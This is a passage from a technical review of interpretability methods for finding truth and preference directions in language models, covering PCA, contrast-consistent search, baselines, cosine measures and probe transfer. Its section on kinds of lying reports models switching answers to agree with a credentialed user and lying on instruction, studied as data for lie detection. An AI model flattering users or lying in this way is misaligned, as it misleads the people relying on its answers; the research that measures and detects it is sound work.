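Here $\mu$ is the average of all the activations. In the example, the first principal component points along (1, 0.62) and captures 87% of the variance. The false statement at (3,3) scores higher on this component than the true one at (3,1), and a cut-off at the average classifies only two of the four statements correctly, no better than guessing.

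| Method | Direction | True (3,1) | True (5,3) | False (1,1) | False (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | (2, 0) | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Logistic probe, tiny penalty | (1, −1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ridge regression, α = 4 | (2, −1) | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| First principal component | (1, 0.62) | 3.6 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

PCA works only if the property of interest varies more than anything else, so researchers design the dataset to make that likely. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) chose 175 statements about values so that Qwen2.5-14B would support about half and oppose the rest. The first component explained 26.3% of the variance at layer 28 and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions. If the dataset is designed less carefully, the first component may follow the wording instead. When Marks and Tegmark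 read activations at a statement's last word, the main components sometimes grouped statements that ended in "China", whether true or false.

Another option is to apply PCA to the differences within matched pairs. *EasySteer* (2025), a software toolkit for steering, includes this method. The order of subtraction matters because PCA normally subtracts the average difference first. If every difference is true minus false, that step removes what the pairs have in common. Both differences in the example are (2,0), so nothing would remain.

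PCA also doesn't determine the sign of its direction, because $v$ and $-v$ capture the same variance, so even this method usually needs a few labels to identify which end means "true". *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign by majority vote over labelled examples.

### Contrast-consistent search

People can't provide labels for questions they can't answer, so *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS). CCS replaces labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

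CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, $x^+$ and $x^-$, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations and the average "No" activation from all the "No" activations. A probe then gives each text a probability $p$ of being true, and training minimises the average over all pairs of two terms:

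$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \big[p(x^+) - (1-p(x^-))\big]^2$$

$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, but its confidence term is 0.25 per pair. A probe that outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No" has a consistency term of 0.01 and a confidence term of 0.04, for a total loss of only 0.05. To answer the question, CCS averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, which gives 0.85 for "Yes" here.

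The two terms do not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one. Measured accuracy therefore could not fall below 50%. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels. Misleading examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of CCS.

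CCS assumes that few features other than truth behave consistently under negation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe for any yes-or-no feature of the questions can bring both terms of the CCS loss to zero. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana". A probe could give 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No" for those questions, and the reverse for all the others. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms are zero, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on the correct answers.

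The proof shows that such a probe exists, not that training will find it or that a linear probe can express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and ran CCS repeatedly on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, changing only the probe's random starting point between runs. With these words added, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many runs it identified the added word perfectly.

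In a more realistic version, the prompt gave the opinion of a character called Alice, and CCS found her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the probe may only have detected whether the word Alice used matched the answer. Even so, the beliefs of any consistent character would pass CCS's consistency test just as the model's own would, and adding more rules of logic would not exclude them.

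Subtracting the averages does not solve this either. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the subtraction removes the most prominent difference between the two texts, but the next most prominent one may not be knowledge.

CCS also seems to depend less on logical consistency than its name suggests. When Schouten and Bloem dropped the consistency term, accuracy on statements about cities barely changed, from 99% to 98%. When they dropped the confidence term instead, it fell to 70%. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot, so CCS behaves rather like PCA. Schouten and Bloem propose an alternative that finds directions where the sum of the paired activations is small relative to their overall variation. This method has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on a random starting point, but a prominent distractor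 could still meet the criterion.

Researchers still use CCS. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied it to harmful and safe statements in 16 models. As a control, they replaced "not" with a meaningless string. Scores fell in the models that had seemed to separate harmful from safe statements consistently, as expected if the probe was responding to the negation and not just to an extra word.

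### Whose labels

A direction's meaning depends on who or what supplied the labels. For example, a long, polite and wrong answer to a medical question is false according to ground truth, but the model may label it true if asked, and human raters may give it a high score. A fourth kind of label is whether the model would choose to write such an answer if it could do another task instead, which the other three don't measure. Fitting the same method to each kind of label could give four different directions.

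A probe trained on ground-truth labels learns to predict the facts. These labels are the obvious choice for finding a truth direction, but the probe may learn to correct the model's mistakes instead of detecting what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that no well-defined procedure exists for labelling what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, used the model's own answers as labels instead of ground truth. They asked models whether arguments were logically valid and grouped the activations by answer. In one setting, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 82% of the arguments, but only 61% of the valid ones with implausible conclusions. The two sets of labels would therefore differ on almost a fifth of the arguments, and more often where logic conflicts with common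 sense. The model's answers were the right labels for studying its mistakes, but a direction fitted to them may represent only the word the model is about to write.

Some researchers avoid the choice by keeping only statements that the model reliably gets right. Gilg and colleagues did this when they tested their preference probe on true and false statements. This filtering removes statements that the model doesn't know, but also every statement that could distinguish what is true from what the model says is true.

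Gilg and colleagues trained their main probe on the model's choices between tasks, so the direction represents what the model prefers, even when its choices are odd. Training on human ratings would instead give a direction for approval, which is easy to mistake for a truth direction.

### Token, layer and penalty

Researchers also have to decide which token to read, because the same sentence has a different activation at each one. To choose one, Marks and Tegmark ran LLaMA-2-13B on the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced one activation at a time with the activation from the same sentence about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards "TRUE". Three groups of activations affected the answer. The group at the city's name probably represented the city, and the group at the end of the prompt already encoded the answer. The third group lay between them, at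 the statement's last word and full stop, and Marks and Tegmark took it as the best candidate for a representation of the statement's truth.

A poor choice of token can keep a method from finding a direction. In Schouten and Bloem's tests on Llama-2-7B, a version of PCA on pair differences classified statements about cities with 99% accuracy at the answer word, but only 51% at the full stop right after it. CCS got about 98% at both. For preferences, Gilg and colleagues found that the tokens at the boundary between the user's turn and the model's reply gave nearly identical results in Gemma-3-27B, and all did better than an average over the task's own tokens.

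The direction can also change from layer to layer. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) tracked difference-in-means directions for 17 concepts in 29 models. Over the layers where a concept took shape, the average cosine similarity between the first and last directions was 0.285, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Estimation error alone would have lowered it only to about 0.97. Henry's probes did better in later layers, but *How Context Shapes Truth* found that accuracy on true and false statements peaked in the middle layers, so neither choice of layer is a safe default.

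Researchers disagree about how to choose a layer. Gilg and colleagues picked the layer where the probe predicted best. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for layers where steering reliably flipped the model's answers. Lu and colleagues picked layer 28 because the directions from yes-or-no answers and from numerical ratings were most similar there.

The effect of the penalty on a probe's weights depends on the scale of the activations. A dimension with small values needs a large weight to influence the probe's output, so the penalty affects it most. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* therefore rescales every dimension to the same spread before fitting a logistic probe with $\lambda=10$. New activations need the same rescaling before the probe can score them.

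With 20 layers, four tokens and a few penalties, there are hundreds of combinations, and some will score well by luck. Suppose 100 unrelated probes all guess at random on the same 100 balanced test items. Each has an expected accuracy of 50%, but the best will probably score about 62%. Reporting that score would make a useless probe look informative. Real probes at neighbouring layers make similar errors, so picking the best one usually inflates accuracy by less than this, but still inflates it.

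The remedy is a three-way split like the one Gilg and colleagues used, which keeps the data for choosing settings separate from the final test data. Their choice of penalty mattered little. Penalties of 1,000, 4,642 and 21,544 gave correlations of 0.865, 0.870 and 0.862 on the data they used to choose it.

The choice of prompt also affects the results, even for methods that don't use labels. Farquhar and colleagues found that telling Chinchilla to interpret questions literally made CCS and PCA more accurate on a set of common misconceptions. But choosing the prompt with the highest accuracy requires labels.

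### Iterated projection

More than one direction may predict a property, and iterated projection can test for this. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Null It Out* to remove information such as gender. Researchers fit a linear probe and remove its direction from every stored activation, using the same subtraction as in ablation. They then fit a new probe to what is left and repeat the process until no linear probe beats guessing. Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. If the second probe does no better than guessing, the first direction held all the information that a linear probe could use.

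Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on word vectors, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling words with male associations from words with female ones fell from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network was still 85% accurate, so the procedure removes only the information that a linear classifier can use.

The number of rounds also depends on how researchers find each direction. In the four-item example, removing the logistic probe's direction (1,−1) leaves only each item's position along the diagonal, where the order is false, true, false, true. A second probe can still sort three of the four correctly. Removing the difference in means (2,0) instead leaves only each item's second number, which is 1 or 3 in both groups, so a second probe can't tell the groups apart. The same data therefore seem to need two directions with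 the first method but one with the second. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found the same on real word vectors, where a single projection along the difference in means blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of Ravfogel and colleagues' procedure.

Several rounds of successful probes are therefore weak evidence that a model has multiple separate representations of a property. Testing the later directions on new kinds of data helps. When Gilg and colleagues did this for preferences, only the first direction generalized to unfamiliar topics.

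## How directions are compared with each other and with baseline sets

A probe's score means little without a baseline score to compare it with. Suppose a probe predicts a model's preferences among tasks with a correlation of 0.80. If a predictor that uses only each task's topic reaches 0.78, the probe may have learned little beyond topic, but if that predictor reaches only 0.30, topic can't explain most of the probe's success. Each type of baseline tests a different alternative explanation, so a probe that scores higher than one baseline may still score lower than another.

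| Baseline | Rival explanation it tests | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels or control tasks | The probe can fit arbitrary labels | Anything that correlates with the real labels, such as topic |
| The same network with random weights | Any network's activations would do, because they carry the words | Anything the model learned in training, including topic |
| A separate text encoder | The content of the text predicts the label | The model represents content better than the encoder does |
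| The model's output probabilities | The probe finds only what the model would say anyway | The probe had training that the output scores lacked |
| Another agent's preferences | The probe predicts what that agent likes | The probe responds to the wording of a persona prompt |
| Random directions of equal length | Any direction would do | A neighbouring concept |
| Matched sets of stimuli | The matched properties, such as length | Properties that nobody matched |
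| A neighbouring concept | Something broader that both concepts share, such as unpleasantness | A neighbour that nobody tested |

### Random labels

The easiest baseline to run keeps the activations and replaces the labels with random ones. A probe trained this way should get about 50% of held-out items right. If it does much better, something is wrong with the test, perhaps because the same statement appears in both the training and test data.

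In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a harder comparison called a control task, which gives every example of one type the same random label. Their types were words, but for a truth probe they could be cities. Suppose a dataset has 20 statements about each of 50 cities, and a coin flip for each city labels all the statements about Paris "true" and all those about Lima "false". A probe that memorises cities can then do well even on held-out statements. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 90% on truth and 85% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. One that scores 88% and 55% has a selectivity of 33 points and is better evidence, despite its lower accuracy on truth.

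High selectivity is weaker evidence that a representation encodes a property than *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, suggests. A probe for truth that only detects cities will still have high selectivity if most of the true statements are about cities.

Selectivity also depends on the control task and the network being probed. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task may be fairly trivial and unlike language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers switched to a network with random weights. If control accuracy measured only the probe's ability to memorise, it should have stayed the same.

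Shuffling labels within groups tests the more specific explanation that a probe has learned only how often each group's labels are positive. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell successful hidden states from failed ones, in a setting where a state's position might predict success by itself. One control shuffled the labels among the states at each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. A probe that had learned only those rates would do equally well with real and shuffled labels. The probes did better with real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

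A preference researcher could shuffle utilities within each topic in the same way. If this lowers the probe's correlation from 0.80 to 0.60, topic averages alone can account for a correlation of about 0.60.

### Other predictors

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because they had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar test on BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. A simple probe on the activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than guessing, because "wonderful" and "awful" produce different activations even in a random network. A probe on a trained model should at least beat a probe on a random one, but this is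 an easy test to pass.

The text encoder that Gilg and colleagues use sets a higher bar, since it has learned to represent topic and meaning. Comparing the two correlations directly can understate what the probe adds, however. Suppose the probe's predictions correlate with the utilities at 0.80, the encoder's predictions correlate with them at 0.70, and the two sets of predictions correlate with each other at 0.75. The partial correlation is then

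$$\frac{0.80 - 0.70\times 0.75}{\sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.75^2)}} \approx 0.58$$

After controlling for the encoder's predictions, the probe's predictions still correlate with the utilities at 0.58. This remaining correlation could reflect an evaluation, or the model could simply represent the tasks better than the encoder does. The baseline can also be too strict because, as Gilg and colleagues point out, an encoder probe trained on utilities may itself pick up some evaluative structure.

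Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied a correction of this kind to a study that compared how far apart demographic groups are in Mistral-7B's activations with how differently they answer surveys. A small encoder given only the groups' descriptions produced correlations of 0.21 to 0.64 with the survey differences, depending on the type of group. One attention head still had correlations of 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six types after controlling for the encoder.

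Truth probes are usually compared with the model's own output. Suppose a probe classifies 85% of statements correctly and the model's stated answers are right 70% of the time. The 15-point gap may overstate the model's hidden knowledge, because the probe was fitted to labels and the model's answers were not. If researchers use the same labels to fit a better cut-off for the model's probability of "true", and accuracy rises to 80%, the gap shrinks to 5 points.

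When a probe trained on one character predicts another character's choices, the first character's own preferences are a useful baseline. Suppose a probe trained on the Assistant predicts a pirate persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.65. If the Assistant's and the pirate's utilities correlate at 0.60, a probe that only reproduced the Assistant's preferences would do almost as well. If they correlate at 0.10, such a probe would do much worse, so the original probe must be picking up something about the pirate. This could still be the wording of the prompt that describes the pirate.

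### Cosine, correlation and covariance

To find out whether two directions are the same, researchers most often compute their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. The formula uses no activations, so the result doesn't reflect how activations vary. An alternative is to project every activation in a dataset onto both directions and correlate the two sets of values.

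The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose each activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with variance 100 and the second with variance 1. The directions $u=(1,1)$ and $v=(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Their readouts are $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and $x_1$ dominates both. The correlation is

$$\frac{100-1}{100+1}\approx 0.98$$

The opposite can happen too. In the same data, $(0.1,1)$ and $(-0.1,1)$ have a cosine of 0.98, but their readouts don't correlate at all.

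Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, build the variances into the cosine. They call the result Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v)=\frac{u^\top \Sigma v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma u)(v^\top \Sigma v)}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data. The numerator is the covariance of the two readouts and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations, so the ratio is the correlation of the readouts on the test data. It is again 0.98 for $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. The name can mislead because the Mahalanobis distance in statistics uses the inverse of the covariance matrix. Using the inverse here would wrongly give −0.98.

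In Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a truth probe trained on one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for the plain cosine. Ying and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, which effectively varied along fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions. Some of the measure's success is automatic, because two probes whose readouts correlate perfectly on a dataset must rank its statements identically. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) also found that other similarity measures outperformed the plain cosine when the variance of text embeddings was concentrated in a few directions. Removing the top ten directions nearly eliminated this advantage, while removing ten random ones did not.

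The cosine is still the right measure for some questions about steering, because adding $\alpha v$ to an activation changes its readout along $u$ by $\alpha\,u^\top v$. In the first example this change is zero, no matter how closely the readouts correlate.

A correlation also depends on the dataset, which matters when comparing truth with preference. Suppose a truth readout and a preference readout both average 1 on true statements and −1 on false ones, and each has independent noise with variance 0.25. Over a balanced dataset, they correlate at $1/1.25=0.80$, but they don't correlate within the true statements or within the false ones. Two unrelated directions could produce this result if the model happened to favour the true statements. To tell the two readouts apart, researchers need statements on which truth and preference differ, such as unwelcome truths.

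### Chance levels

Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that $u$ lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of $v$, a random unit vector. The squares of the $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and have equal averages, so each average is $1/d$. The cosine has a mean of 0 by symmetry, so its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt d$. For Gemma-3-27B, which has $d=5{,}376$ dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.014. A cosine of 0.05 is more than three standard deviations from zero and looks like strong evidence that two directions are related.

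However, this calculation assumes isotropic directions, which are equally likely to point anywhere. Directions extracted from activations tend to lean towards the few dimensions along which activations vary most. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a truth direction captured 7.5% of the variance on average across nine tasks, and only about 1% or less in five of them. A single direction perpendicular to it captured 27% on average. Two unrelated directions can both include some of this dominant direction, especially when they are estimated from few examples.

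If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along principal component $i$, the cosines of random directions with the same uneven variance have a standard deviation of roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

With equal variances, the standard deviation of the cosine is $1/\sqrt d$. But if 100 of the 5,376 components have variance 50 and the rest have variance 1, the standard deviation is 0.049, and a cosine of 0.05 is unremarkable. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also found a larger spread in a Llama model when comparing what adjacent layers add to the residual stream for different tokens. The cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the 0.016 expected for isotropic vectors with 4,096 dimensions.

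A fairer baseline uses random directions that have the same covariance as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, generate two artificial activations and subtract one from the other:

$$d=x_1-x_2,\qquad x_1,x_2\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\Sigma)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of real activations. Lee and Heimersheim used these covariance-matched directions to re-examine a puzzle about sparse autoencoders, which rebuild an activation from a small number of learned features. Replacing a real activation with the rebuilt one changed the model's output much more than moving the same distance in an isotropic direction. The effect was mostly close to that of covariance-matched directions, though this varied by layer, so much of the puzzle had come from using isotropic directions as the baseline.

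A baseline can also be hard to beat because it contains directions similar to the one being tested. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) compared a steering direction in Qwen3-14B with several sets of 320 random directions. In one set the directions were isotropic, and none steered as strongly as the real one. Another set was built from the same sentence pairs as the real direction, but with the order of subtraction within each pair chosen at random. A quarter of these directions had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four steered more strongly than the real direction, but all four were close to being copies of it, with cosines above 0.80.

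Interpreting a cosine requires a realistic maximum as well as a chance level, because two estimates of the same direction never match exactly. When Gilg and colleagues dropped one of their five sources of tasks and refitted the probe, the new direction had a cosine of between 0.705 and 0.959 with the original, depending on which source they dropped. So a cosine of 0.7 between a truth direction and a preference direction could be about as high as one could expect even if the two directions were the same.

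Researchers can estimate the maximum cosine that noisy estimates allow by extracting each direction twice, from separate halves of the data. If the two truth directions have a cosine of 0.8 and the two preference directions a cosine of 0.5, a perfect match between truth and preference would give a cosine of about $\sqrt{0.8\times0.5}\approx0.63$. A measured cosine of 0.30 is almost half that maximum. This assumes the errors in the estimates are unrelated.

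### A worked comparison

Suppose researchers want to know whether a truth direction also responds to preference. They collect 100 tasks that a model usually chooses (the preference-aligned set) and 100 that it usually turns down (the baseline set), then compute the readout along the truth direction at each of 40 layers. The difference in mean readout is largest at layer 22, where the preferred tasks average 1.2 and the baseline tasks average 0.8. The standard deviation within each set is 1.

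The gap is 0.4 standard deviations. This is modest, since a random preferred task would have a higher readout than a random baseline task only about 61% of the time. The standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{100}}\approx 0.14$$

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.68 and excludes zero. This covers the uncertainty that comes from having only 200 tasks.

The researchers also need to know whether other directions would show the same gap. They draw 999 covariance-matched random directions at layer 22 and find that 30 of them have a gap of at least 0.4, in either direction. The truth direction is therefore at about the 97th percentile, and the p-value is

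$$p=\frac{1+30}{1+999}=0.031$$

The added 1 counts the truth direction itself, so the p-value can never be zero. With only 99 random directions, the p-value could not fall below 0.01, however large the gap.

The researchers chose layer 22 because it had the largest gap of the 40 layers, so the result is weaker evidence than it first appears. If the truth direction had nothing to do with preference, the gap at each layer would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.14, and the largest of 40 independent gaps would average about 0.31. The chance of a gap of 0.4 or more would be 0.2% at a layer chosen in advance, but about 9% at the best of 40 independent layers. Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the true chance is somewhere between these two figures.

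To find how large a gap the search would produce by chance, the researchers can repeat the whole search on shuffled data. They reassign the 200 tasks to the two sets at random, compute the gap at all 40 layers, keep the largest, and do this 999 times. The real gap has to beat these maximums. Robbani used this method for a search over 1,024 attention heads. With shuffled data, the 95th percentile of the best head's correlation was 0.34 to 0.46, which a reader who didn't know about the search could mistake for a real effect.

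Alternatively, the researchers can choose the layer using half the tasks and measure the gap on the other half. Suppose the gap falls to 0.22. With 50 tasks in each set, the standard error is 0.2, so the interval now runs from about −0.17 to 0.61. This includes both zero and the original estimate, so the researchers need more tasks. Robbani's results show a similar drop for groups defined by age and political party. The best head had a correlation of 0.74 when selected and scored on the same data, but 0.59 to 0.63 when scored on data not used to select it.

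*One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) looks for the first layer at which the signal passes a threshold and stays above it, instead of the best layer. This measures when the information becomes available rather than where it is strongest.

### Unmatched baseline sets

Even a gap that survives all these checks can be spurious. Suppose the truth readout in the example doesn't depend on preference at all, but averages 1.5 for fiction tasks and 0.5 for maths tasks. The model likes fiction, so the two sets contain different mixtures:

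| | Preference-aligned set | Baseline set | Average readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction tasks | 70 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Maths tasks | 30 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Average readout of the set | 1.2 | 0.8 | |

The gap of 0.4 comes entirely from topic. Comparing fiction with fiction and maths with maths would give a gap of zero.

More data would not help. With 10,000 tasks in each set and the same mixtures, the interval would narrow to between 0.37 and 0.43, but the gap would still have nothing to do with preference. Held-out tasks would have the same mixtures and show the same gap. Shuffling tasks between the sets would not reveal the problem either, because it evens out the topics along with the preferences, so the real gap would look large next to the shuffled ones.

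Length and tone can also produce a gap. If the readout rises by 0.01 for every word and the preferred tasks are 40 words longer on average, the gap is again 0.4. If people tend to use more cheerful wording for the preferred tasks, the readout may be measuring cheerfulness.

An unmatched contrast can also make directions look alike. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, the changed prompts made the six mean differences look alike.

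Pairing each preferred task with a rejected one that has the same topic, length and tone controls for those differences, but it can also remove part of what researchers want to measure. If the model prefers fiction because it is fiction, a comparison within topics will miss that real preference. It therefore makes sense to report the gap both with and without matching.

The preferred tasks may still be easier or less harmful than their partners. Researchers can test this by extracting a direction for the neighbouring concept, such as easiness, and checking whether it produces the same gap. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, faced this problem because pain has no clean opposite. Someone without pain is not necessarily calm or cheerful, so contrasting pain with calm could produce a direction for general unpleasantness. They contrasted sentences about pain with several control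 groups that each share one property with pain, including sentences about fear and harmless bodily sensations. They later added sentences about sadness and painless injuries, because a direction could pass the first controls and still track either one.

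## Probing for truth: how well directions predict and how far they carry over

The first truth probes seemed to work on almost any subject. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell collected about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, mostly with good results. Burns and colleagues had already found truth-like directions without using labels. Marks and Tegmark later found directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures.

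Levinstein and Herrmann then rebuilt the methods of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues on LLaMA-30B and tested them on simple variations. The supervised probes failed on sentences containing "not", and more training data hardly helped. Even probes trained on all the positive statements plus 550 labelled negations about companies did poorly on negated scientific facts. CCS reached a very low loss but classified only 50% to 57% of statements correctly, barely above the minimum its scoring allows.

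Later probes have done better, at least on statements like these. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical transformations of them and on question-answering tasks. But some models had no consistent truth direction. More capable models had stronger truth directions, and the difference was clearest on negated statements.

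### Negation and depth

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* attributes much of the trouble with negation to the choice of layer. The researchers trained a separate probe at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards. On statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probes had an AUROC of about 0 (guessing gives 0.5) between layers 4 and 10.

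An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would do this, because "not" reverses the truth of the sentence without changing the match. In the middle layers, the probe worked on sentences with and without "not".

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed in 2024 that representing truth requires a two-dimensional subspace. The readout along one direction flips when a sentence is negated, while the readout along the other, general direction doesn't. In Llama-3.1-8B, the flipping direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about a third at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction explained the larger share after that. The two-dimensional subspace therefore looks like a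 stage in the model's processing, which layer 12 alone could not reveal.

This can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's findings, because they read activations from late layers, well after the model should have processed "not". Their supervised probes were small neural networks, which can fit more incidental features than linear probes can. LLaMA-30B was also an early and fairly weak model, so the link Bao and colleagues found between capability and consistency under negation may matter more here than depth.

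### Testing all four criteria for belief

Mendozza and Søgaard trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on single attention heads, and judged the results by Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy because their activations separated true statements from false ones. They also met the use criterion, since steering along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard tested it with calibrated probes, whose outputs can be read as probabilities, and by applying probes trained on one dataset to another.

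The probes had to be trained on diverse data to find directions that were consistent across domains. This is compatible with Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement, since they allow that what counts as uniform depends on the methods available. The result leaves open whether such a direction would work on a kind of statement missing from the training data.

The results were particularly good for single heads, possibly because each head contributes only a small part of the residual stream, so a truth signal in its output is mixed with less other information. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which counts a state as a belief if it plays the right role. The moderate coherence is the main weakness in their argument.

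### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues made the most systematic study of transfer. They built five sets of true and false statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Each ethical statement pairs an action with a verdict on whether it was wrong. The other four sets have about 1,200 statements each.

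They then added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a multiple-choice science question, then asked it again after a user with impressive credentials had endorsed an option. If the model switched its answer to agree with the user, the new answer counted as a lie. In the honest control, the same user endorsed the model's first answer and the model kept it. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. The user then expected false statements, so a true statement counted as a lie.

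On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it had trained on. Transfer was much less even:

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional truth | Empirical truth | 0.99 |
| Any one of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or expectation-inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional truth | 0.60 |
| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
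| All the sets together | Every set | About as good as the best single-set probe |

The geometry of the probes matches this pattern almost exactly, but this only describes the failures in another way and doesn't explain their cause.

The labels in the expectation-inverted set are the opposite of literal truth, so a probe for literal truth should have an AUROC near 0, and a probe for giving users what they expect should be near 1. The actual figure fits neither, so the instruction to pretend seems to have disturbed the readout itself. The 0.28 in the other direction is easier to explain, because a probe trained on this set learns to score true statements as dishonest, and some of that carries over.

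Some of the sycophantic answers counted as lies may reflect a real change of belief. A model that defers to a self-described Stanford physics professor may have revised its estimate of the answer, as a student reasonably might, and a truth probe should then not flag the new answer as false. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when it had been confident or correct. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the cases where the model had been confident, and then only those where it had been correct. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since an expert's opinion is some evidence even against a confident view.

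Post-training seems to have widened the gap. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth detected sycophantic lying with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had only been pre-trained. The AUROCs were 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The same change appeared in two Qwen models, but only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. However, training that rewards agreement could also change both the behaviour and the geometry without either causing the other.

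A probe may fail to transfer because the model represents different kinds of truth separately, because truth was correlated with something else in the probe's training data, or because the model hasn't computed the answer by the layer the probe reads. Each cause needs a different remedy, and researchers can often tell the causes apart.

### Separate representations or a shared one

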